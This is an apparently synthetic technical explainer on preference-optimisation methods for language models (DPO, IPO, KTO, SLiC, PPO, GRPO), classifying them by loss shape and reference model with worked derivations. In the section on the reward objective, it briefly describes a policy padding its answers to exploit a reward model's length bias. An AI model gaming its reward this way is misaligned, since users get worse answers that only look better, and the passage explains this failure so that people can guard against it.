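# Classifying preference-optimisation methods by loss shape and reference model

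## What does preference optimisation train a model to do?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between answers. For a given prompt, a judge (a person or another model) picks the better of two answers, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. Developers usually apply it after pretraining the model on a very large body of text and then training it on example answers. They use it for qualities such as helpfulness or caution, which are hard to write down as a single correct output.

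The approach grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model learns to predict the judgments and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to maximise the predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train on the comparisons with one ordinary loss and no separate reward model. This method, DPO, spread quickly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used it or a variant. Many modified losses followed, including IPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed in use. To ask whether methods with similar formulas also produce models that behave alike, or that change in the same way internally, one first needs to know what the formulas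 measure.

### The probability of an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the prompt $x$ and whatever part of the answer already exists, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are minute, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

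$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. It defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt and is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Suppose an answer has forty tokens and the model gives each a probability of about 0.37. The answer's log-probability is then −40, which corresponds to a probability of about four in a billion billion. Almost any particular text of that length is very improbable, so the low value doesn't mean the answer is bad. Differences in log-probability are more informative. An answer at −38 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as one at −40. Answers of different lengths are harder to compare, because each extra token adds another negative term.

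Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) directly raises the log-probability of collected good answers, token by token. It usually comes before preference optimisation. SFT has no examples of what to avoid, so its effect on the probability of a slightly worse answer depends on how much that answer has in common with the good one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts the two methods by their training target, which is a curated answer in SFT and a ranking of candidate answers in preference optimisation.

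### From comparisons to rewards

A preference dataset consists of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). Comparisons are popular because they are easy to collect and fairly reliable. Zhao remarks that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 points and still be confident which of two answers is more accurate. The choice of rejected answers matters a good deal. If they are all obviously bad, the model can learn coarse habits of format or refusal but little about subtle factual errors. If the two answers are nearly the same, the labels become noisy.

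To get from such labels to something that an optimiser can use, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

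If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, to about 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't determine how good an answer is in absolute terms. The derivation of DPO depends on this invariance.

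Nobody should take the model literally as a theory of human judgment. It implies that preferences are broadly transitive and that one scale fits all raters, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences violate both: people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison, and annotators differ among themselves. The attraction is that it yields a simple loss. To train a reward model $r_\phi$, one minimises the average of

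$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset, which is logistic regression on differences of reward.

### The reward objective and its best policy

With a reward in hand, one could simply train the policy to produce the highest-scoring answers. The trouble is that the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, and outside that range its scores are guesses. Zhao gives the example of length. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications; the reward model picks up length as a predictor; the policy then pads its answers, which score well and serve the user worse. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training:

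$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly it is penalised. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and, as Rafailov and colleagues note, also preserves variety in the answers, so that the policy doesn't collapse onto a few high-reward ones.

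This objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only some rearrangement. Fix one prompt. Since both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, they combine into the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]
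=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Its sum is the partition function

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

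The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with the probability of each answer multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

An example with only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model and with rewards 1 and 0, shows the effect of $\beta$. At $\beta=1$ the best policy gives the better answer with probability 0.73. At $\beta=10$ that probability is 0.52, close to the reference model's 0.5, and at $\beta=0.1$ the odds in favour of the better answer are about 22,000 to one. The proof covers all possible distributions, but a real network with finitely many parameters may not be able to reach the best one.

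### How the DPO loss follows

As a recipe the formula for $\pi^*$ is useless. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{250}$ answers of fifty tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

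The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. It is exactly the kind of constant that comparisons cannot detect, so when one subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the preferred answer, it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Everything on the right is computable from two models and two texts. What remains is to put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace the ideal $\pi^*$ by the policy in training and minimise the negative log-likelihood of the labels, averaged over the dataset. On a single pair this loss is

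$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(u_w-u_l),\qquad u_i=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big]$$

where $i$ stands for $w$ or $l$.

The quantity $u$ acts as a reward and is known as the implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function can be written in this form, up to the undetectable constant, provided the reference gives every answer some probability.

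Grouping the four log-probabilities by model rather than by answer makes the formula easier to read. The policy's margin is $m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The reference margin $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Their difference, $h=m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the relative margin, and the DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$. Recent work still builds on this loss. For example, *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) extends it to several objectives at once.

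### A running pair

In a hypothetical preference pair, a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The preferred answer includes an important caveat, while the rejected answer reads more smoothly but omits it. The reference model, which was not trained on the judge's preferences, assigns a slightly higher probability to the rejected answer.

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
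|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −40 | −38 | −2 |
| Log-probability under the policy after some training | −42 | −50 | 8 |
| Change | −2 | −12 | 10 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both margins are initially −2, the relative margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$. After training, the relative margin is $8-(-2)=10$. With $\beta=0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)\approx 0.313$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy's implicit reward now gives the preferred answer a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison, up from 50 per cent.

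The loss has fallen even though the preferred answer has become less likely. Its log-probability has dropped from −40 to −42, which makes it about 7.4 times less probable, but the rejected answer's has dropped much further. If the policy had instead raised the preferred answer to −30 and left the rejected one at −38, the relative margin would again be 10 and the loss again 0.313. The DPO loss is the same for both outcomes because it depends only on this margin.

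The reference margin is negative for this pair, so *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) would call the reference pessimistic about it. Two of the ten points of relative margin offset the reference's preference for the rejected answer, and only the other eight put the preferred answer ahead.

The same relative margin can also produce very different losses depending on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.5$ for summarisation, at which a relative margin of 10 would give a loss of less than 0.01. At $\beta=0.05$, a value used in the DPO runs of *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the loss would be about 0.47. Comparing raw losses between two runs is therefore of little use unless $\beta$ is the same.

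### Where the answers come from

DPO takes its answers from a file. Classical RLHF has the policy write new ones as training goes on.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard algorithm for this before DPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it as a general reinforcement-learning method. In each round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The trainer usually subtracts $\beta\,(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from each score, so that the KL penalty becomes part of the reward. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect at each point of the answer. PPO uses the rewards and these predictions to estimate an advantage for each token, which is positive when the outcome was better than predicted. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage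 and lowers that of the rest. To keep one batch from moving the policy too far, PPO computes the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability under the policy that generated the sample, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than a fifth does not improve the objective any further. The older policy in this ratio is a snapshot from the latest round of sampling, whereas the reference model stays frozen throughout training.

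Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function. The value network takes a lot of compute and, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) emphasises, is hard to train when only the last token of an answer receives a reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer the advantage $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that prompt. The reward may come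 from a reward model or from a program that checks the result. The version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds a KL penalty to the clipped objective, while the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out, so readers cannot tell from "GRPO" in a paper's title whether the method used a reference model.

Offline methods, of which DPO is the best known, train on a fixed dataset of answers and judgments. During training, the policy only assigns probabilities to existing texts. This is simpler and takes less compute than generating new answers, and because the reference model's log-probabilities never change, developers can compute them once and store them. Ideally, the reference model itself produced the answers. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets from other models. Where the model that produced the data is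 not available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch. According to Lambert, the most commonly suggested reason why DPO and its relatives tend to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons is that they rely on texts from earlier or other models. But the DPO loss does not require a fixed dataset. In online versions, the policy generates new answers, a judge or reward model turns them into new pairs, and the loss formula stays the same. A comparison of DPO with PPO that changes both the loss and the source of the answers therefore cannot show which of the two made the difference.

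### What one can measure afterwards

After training, a researcher can examine the text the model generates, the probabilities it gives to chosen texts, or its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute. A claim that two methods "do the same thing" can be true of one of these and false of another.

Most evaluations judge the text a model generates, which is also what users see. In MT-Bench, a common example, a model answers a fixed set of questions and a second language model grades the answers. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) object in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* that evaluation of preference methods still relies largely on generated text and so treats the model as a black box.

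An offline loss acts on answer probabilities, which are less closely tied to the text a model generates than one might expect. After training, the policy in the running example makes the preferred answer about 3,000 times as probable as the rejected one ($e^8$), but its chance of writing that preferred answer word for word is still less than one in a billion billion. It will write some third text, whose probability this pair's margin does not measure. Training on thousands of pairs is meant to move the probabilities of unseen answers in the same general direction, but no formula above guarantees that it will. For the same reason, it is useful to log both probabilities and not just their difference. Zhao lists the preferred and rejected log-likelihoods among the quantities to monitor during training, along with the KL divergence from the reference.

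The simplest tool for studying activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's internal state. Sinha and colleagues feed the model both answers in a pair, subtract one answer's final-token activations from the other's, and train the probe to predict from the difference which answer was preferred. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in that layer in an easily readable form, but this does not prove that the model uses it. They also use sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active "features" from a large dictionary, and crosscoders, which learn one such dictionary for two models at once so that researchers can see which features survived training and which changed. Showing that a feature has an effect requires an intervention, in which the researcher alters an activation and observes the output.

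### Two questions for sorting the methods

Zhao writes the direct preference losses in one common form,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\Phi\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $s_\theta$ is some score that the policy gives to an answer and $\Phi$ turns the difference of scores into a loss. DPO uses the implicit reward for $s_\theta$ and $-\log\sigma$ for $\Phi$. The template does not fit everything. PPO and GRPO have no pairs to subtract, and a method may add further terms. It does separate two choices that the finished formulas tend to run together.

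Methods differ in the shape of the loss $\Phi$ and in how the score $s_\theta$ is defined. The shape of $\Phi$ determines how the push on a pair changes as the margin grows. In DPO the push weakens but always points the same way, whereas IPO sets a target for the relative margin, and the push reverses once the policy has passed it. The definition of $s_\theta$ determines what the policy is compared with. DPO measures each answer against a frozen reference model, so a pair's margin depends only on how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer since training began. SimPO scores answers by the policy's own probabilities alone. Either loss shape can be used with or without a reference model.

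## What makes a preference loss saturating or non-saturating?

Many curves could serve as the loss shape $\Phi$, since it only has to slope downwards as the policy comes to favour the preferred answer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's implicit reward as the score and leave the curve open. The loss on one pair is then

$$\ell=\Phi(\beta h)$$

where $h$ is the relative margin, as before. They treat the problem as one of classification: given two answers, guess which one the judge preferred. Ideally one would minimise the share of wrong guesses. Gradient descent can't use that count, because it drops from 1 to 0 at $h=0$ and is flat everywhere else. Statisticians have long replaced it with curves that have a slope, and three of these correspond to existing preference methods. The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO (identity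 preference optimisation) and the hinge loss gives SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration).

Tang and colleagues require $\Phi$ to slope downwards at zero ($\Phi'(0)<0$). Training starts at $h=0$ on every pair, so this condition makes the first step widen the margin. It does not determine what happens once the margin is large.

### The gradient weight

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $\beta\,\Phi'(\beta h)\,\nabla_\theta h$. Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, so with learning rate $\eta$ one step on a single pair is

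$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,w(h)\,\nabla_\theta h,\qquad w(h)=-\beta\,\Phi'(\beta h)$$

The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing to $\nabla_\theta h$, which is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ minus that of $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Every loss of this form therefore moves the parameters along the same line. The gradient weight $w(h)$ determines how far they move and whether the margin widens ($w(h) > 0$) or narrows ($w(h) < 0$).

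For DPO, $\Phi(z)=-\log\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. Its derivative is $-e^{-z}/(1+e^{-z})$, which equals $-\sigma(-z)$, and so

$$w_{\mathrm{DPO}}(h)=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected answer wins. At the start it is one half, so with $\beta=0.1$ the weight is 0.05. In the running pair, where the relative margin has reached 10, the weight is $0.1\times\sigma(-1)\approx 0.027$, so DPO still widens the margin at a little over half the initial strength. At a relative margin of 30 the weight is about 0.005. As the margin grows, the weight approaches zero but always stays positive.

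A preference loss is saturating if its gradient with respect to the margin shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. The margin can still increase without limit, because the gradient never reaches zero or changes sign. Under IPO, the standard non-saturating loss, the margin settles at a finite value.

### Losses that stop or pull back

The hinge loss is $\Phi(z)=\max(0,1-z)$. It slopes down at a constant rate until $z=1$ and is flat from there on, so its weight is $\beta$ while $h<1/\beta$ and zero once $h>1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ the corner lies at a relative margin of exactly 10. The running pair has just arrived there, and the hinge loss has stopped acting on it. (At the corner itself the slope is undefined, and software normally takes it to be zero.)

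This is the version of the hinge loss in Tang and colleagues' family. According to *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the original SLiC instead compares the policy's own margin with a constant $\delta$, without a reference model, and adds a language-modelling term. At $\delta=10$, its hinge term would still have a non-zero gradient on the running pair, whose policy margin is 8.

IPO replaces the hinge with a parabola. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues derive this loss in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* from a different objective, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also sets out. The objective is to maximise the probability that the policy's answer beats an answer from some fixed opponent, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, where $\tau$ plays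 the role of $\beta$ in RLHF. The best policy has the same form as in the RLHF derivation, with the probability of winning in place of the reward, so the ideal relative margin between two answers is the difference of their winning probabilities divided by $\tau$. This margin is finite because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The derivation does not assume a Bradley-Terry model, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out.

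Nobody knows the winning probabilities, but each label is a noisy observation of them. Read in one order, the pair has outcome 1 and calls for $h=1/\tau$. Read in the other order it has outcome 0, which calls for $-h=0$. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac12\Big(h-\frac1\tau\Big)^2+\tfrac12h^2=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The rest is the IPO loss, a squared distance from the target $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau=0.1$.

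Multiplying the loss by $\tau^2$ turns it into $(\tau h-\tfrac12)^2$, the scaling used from here on, and differentiating gives a straight line:

$$w_{\mathrm{IPO}}(h)=\tau-2\tau^2h$$

IPO's weight starts at 0.1, falls to zero at the target, and is −0.1 at the running pair's relative margin of 10. At that point, IPO would reduce the margin as strongly as it increased it at the start.

| Gradient weight at relative margin | −10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
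|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO), β = 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.000005 |
| Hinge, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO), τ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1.9 |

The hinge loss does not fit neatly into a two-way classification. Like IPO's squared loss, it stops increasing the margin at a set point, but it does not pull the margin back if training on other pairs carries it further. Tang and colleagues group it with IPO. In their first group (logistic, exponential and Savage losses), the margin keeps growing while the gradient vanishes. In their second (hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses), the margin stops growing or is pulled back. This grouping suits their question of how strongly a loss holds the policy near the reference, but only the squared loss on their list has a restoring force.

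IPO's target is relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows this by rewriting the loss as a regression of the policy's margin on the reference margin plus $1/(2\tau)$. For the running pair, the target is $-2+5=3$. If the reference margin were −8, the target would be −3, and a policy that reached it would still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one.

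The target is also the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) contrasts this with DPO, which is meant to match the true difference in reward. A uniform target pushes nearly equal answers further apart than the judgments support, and it ends the training signal too early when one answer is far better. This contrast slightly overstates DPO's advantage, because DPO can only estimate the true difference if the labels contain some disagreement. With a single unanimous label, the estimated difference keeps growing.

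### Scale, and the first steps of training

Papers write the IPO loss with different constants, so the same $\beta$ can give different target margins. Tang and colleagues, like Raheja and Pochhi, write it as $(\beta h-1)^2$, which has its target at $1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 10, and the running pair would already be there. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* has $\tfrac12$ in place of 1, so its target at the same $\beta$ is 5, half as large.

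Neither the size of the loss nor the size of the weight is comparable between losses, because both depend on constant factors. IPO's weight for the running pair, for example, is −0.1 with the factor $\tau^2$ and −10 without it. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the weight's sign or where it crosses zero.

Early in training the two classes are hard to tell apart. For small $h$, Tang and colleagues replace $\Phi$ by its Taylor expansion,

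$$\Phi(\beta h)\approx\Phi(0)+\Phi'(0)\,\beta h+\tfrac12\Phi''(0)\,\beta^2h^2$$

which is again a parabola, with its lowest point at $h=-\Phi'(0)/\big(\beta\,\Phi''(0)\big)$. For the logistic loss $\Phi'(0)=-\tfrac12$ and $\Phi''(0)=\tfrac14$, so the lowest point lies at $2/\beta$. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ therefore sets off as if it were IPO with a target of 20. At a relative margin of 10 the parabola predicts a weight of 0.025, very close to the true 0.027. At 20 it predicts zero while DPO still pushes with 0.012, and from there the two part company for good. An experiment that ends while most margins are small compared with $1/\beta$ can't say much about loss shape.

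The expansion implies that DPO needs a larger $\beta$ than $(\beta h-1)^2$ to stay equally close to the reference, because with the same $\beta$ its apparent target is twice as far away. In a summarisation experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss performed best near $\beta=1$ and most other losses near 10. The direction agrees with the theory, but the factor is rough, since elsewhere in the same paper they report a best value of about 1 for the logistic loss.

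### KTO weights each answer separately

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) doesn't fit the form $\Phi(\beta h)$ because it doesn't use pairs, only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues based its loss on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and their sensitivity declines with distance from that point. The theory's standard value function contains an exponent that caused numerical problems, so they used the logistic function instead.

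KTO's loss depends on $r=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training. KTO compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is an average change over the policy's own answers. *SLIME* (2026) writes the loss as $\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big)$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))$ for an undesirable one, where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example.

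The derivative of $\sigma(a)$ is $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)$. Holding $z_0$ fixed, one gets the same expression in both cases apart from the direction of the push:

$$w_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a),\qquad a=\beta(r-z_0)$$

Training raises $r$ for a desirable answer and lowers it for an undesirable one. The weight is a bell-shaped function of $r$ that peaks at $\lambda\beta/4$ at the reference point and never changes sign. KTO therefore saturates as answers move in the intended direction, like DPO, but its weight also shrinks for answers far on the wrong side. With $\beta=0.1$, $\lambda=1$ and $z_0=0$, a desirable answer whose log-probability has fallen by 50 gets a weight of 0.0007, while a DPO pair at a relative margin of −50 gets 0.099, almost the maximum. KTO's small weight is an advantage if the label was a mistake, but if the example was merely hard, the policy fails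 to learn it.

In the running pair, the preferred answer has changed by −2 and the rejected one by −12. With the same settings, KTO pushes the preferred answer up with weight 0.025 and the rejected one down with weight 0.018. If the preferred answer had instead gained 10 and the rejected one had not changed, DPO's weight would still be 0.027, because the margin is still 10. KTO's weights would be 0.020 and 0.025, so the rejected answer would now get the larger one. A taxonomy that describes KTO's weight as a bell-shaped function of the margin therefore merges two separate weights into one.

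The Savage loss, $\Phi(z)=1/(1+e^{z})^2$, has weight $2\beta\,\sigma(\beta h)\,\sigma(-\beta h)^2$, which does have a hump as a function of the margin itself and fades at both ends. Tang and colleagues include this loss in a family they describe as convex, but it isn't convex, because a convex loss can't have a weight that rises and then falls.

### The margin as a quantity moving in time

The gradient weight measures how strongly the loss pushes on the margin at one moment. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) treats the margin as a moving point whose speed is the gradient weight, and solves for its path over time.

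They simplify heavily. The prompt has only two possible answers, and the policy consists of two adjustable numbers, $\theta_w$ and $\theta_l$, with

$$\pi_\theta(y_w)=\frac{e^{\theta_w}}{e^{\theta_w}+e^{\theta_l}}$$

so that the policy's margin is simply $\theta_w-\theta_l$. Training runs in continuous time, as if the steps were infinitely small. Gradient descent then raises $\theta_w$ at the rate $\eta\,w(h)$ and lowers $\theta_l$ at the same rate. The margin grows at $2\eta\,w(h)$, and since the reference margin is constant, so does $h$. Choosing the unit of time to absorb the factor $2\eta$ leaves

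$$\frac{dh}{dt}=w(h)$$

For DPO this is $\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta h}}$. The exponential is in the way, so substitute $u=e^{\beta h}$. Then $\frac{du}{dt}=\beta u\,\frac{dh}{dt}$, which gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2u}{1+u}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Big(\frac1u+1\Big)\,du=\beta^2\,dt\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\log u+u=\beta^2t+C$$

Training starts at $h=0$, where $u=1$ and hence $C=1$. Later on $u$ is much larger than $\log u$, so $u\approx\beta^2t$ and

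$$h(t)\approx\frac1\beta\log(\beta^2t)$$

DPO's margin grows without bound, but only as the logarithm of time. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution reaches a relative margin of 10 at $t\approx272$, 20 at 839, 30 at 2,209 and 50 at about 15,200. Each further increase of 10 takes nearly $e\approx2.7$ times as long as the previous one.

IPO's equation, $\frac{dh}{dt}=\tau-2\tau^2h$, is easier. Let $d=h-\frac{1}{2\tau}$ be the distance from the target. The constant drops out and $\frac{dd}{dt}=-2\tau^2d$, which describes exponential decay:

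$$h(t)=\frac{1}{2\tau}+\Big(h(0)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)e^{-2\tau^2t}$$

Under IPO with $\tau=0.1$, a pair's distance from the target of 5 halves every 35 units of time. By $t=272$, when DPO has reached 10, IPO has reached 4.98 and has almost converged. A pair that started at 10 would fall to 7.5 after 35 units.

The rate $2\tau^2$ holds for the scaled loss $(\tau h-\tfrac12)^2$. With the unscaled loss $(h-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, the equation becomes $\frac{dh}{dt}=\frac1\tau-2h$. The target is the same, but the rate is now 2, which is independent of $\tau$ and a hundred times faster at $\tau=0.1$. Xu and colleagues write the unscaled loss in their main text but derive the rate from the scaled one in the appendix, so their formula implies that halving $\tau$ makes IPO four times slower only in implementations that use the scaled loss. The scaling matters less with Adam, the optimiser most people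 use, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size and so largely cancels a constant factor in the loss.

For a single pair in an arbitrary network, the same argument gives $\frac{dh}{dt}=w(h)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta h\rVert^2$. The squared length of the gradient is positive, so it can change the speed of the motion but not its direction or resting point. Xu and colleagues make the corresponding argument for Adam. Logarithmic growth and exponential decay are therefore exact only in the idealised case where the squared length is constant, but whether the margin has a resting point is more robust. Even so, this only describes where the margin is heading. Every real run stops after finitely many steps, usually with a learning rate that has shrunk towards zero, so every measured margin is finite.

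The larger gap is between training on one pair and training on thousands, because pairs share parameters and a step on one can widen or narrow the margin of another. Xu and colleagues represent these effects with a single constant that they fit to the data. With DPO, the shared gradient comes mostly from pairs the policy has not yet learned. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair with a relative margin of 50 has about one seventy-fifth of the weight of a new pair. The equations also assume that only two answers exist, in which case their probabilities add up to one and cannot both fall. Both fell in the running pair, and the equations do not show where the lost probability went because they describe only the margin.

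### Reversed labels

Suppose that a hundred judges compare the two answers about the medicines and five of them prefer the smooth one without the caveat. For those five labels the roles of the answers are exchanged, so the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ and the weight is $-\beta\,\sigma(\beta h)$. With a fraction $\varepsilon$ of reversed labels, the average weight is

$$w(h)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)-\varepsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta h)=\beta\,\big[1-\varepsilon-\sigma(\beta h)\big]$$

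where the second step uses $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. This weight does cross zero. It does so where $\sigma(\beta h)=1-\varepsilon$, and solving for $h$ gives the resting point

$$h^*_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is $10\times\log19\approx29$. Because $\sigma$ is increasing, the weight is positive below this point and negative above it, so training moves the margin back towards it from either side.

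For IPO, the same averaging combines $\tau-2\tau^2h$ with $-\tau-2\tau^2h$ to give $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\tau-2\tau^2h$. The resting point moves from $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ to $\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2\tau}$, or from 5 to 4.5 in the example, and the rate of approach stays the same. Xu and colleagues call the change in DPO a phase transition because any amount of noise makes $h$ converge instead of growing without limit.

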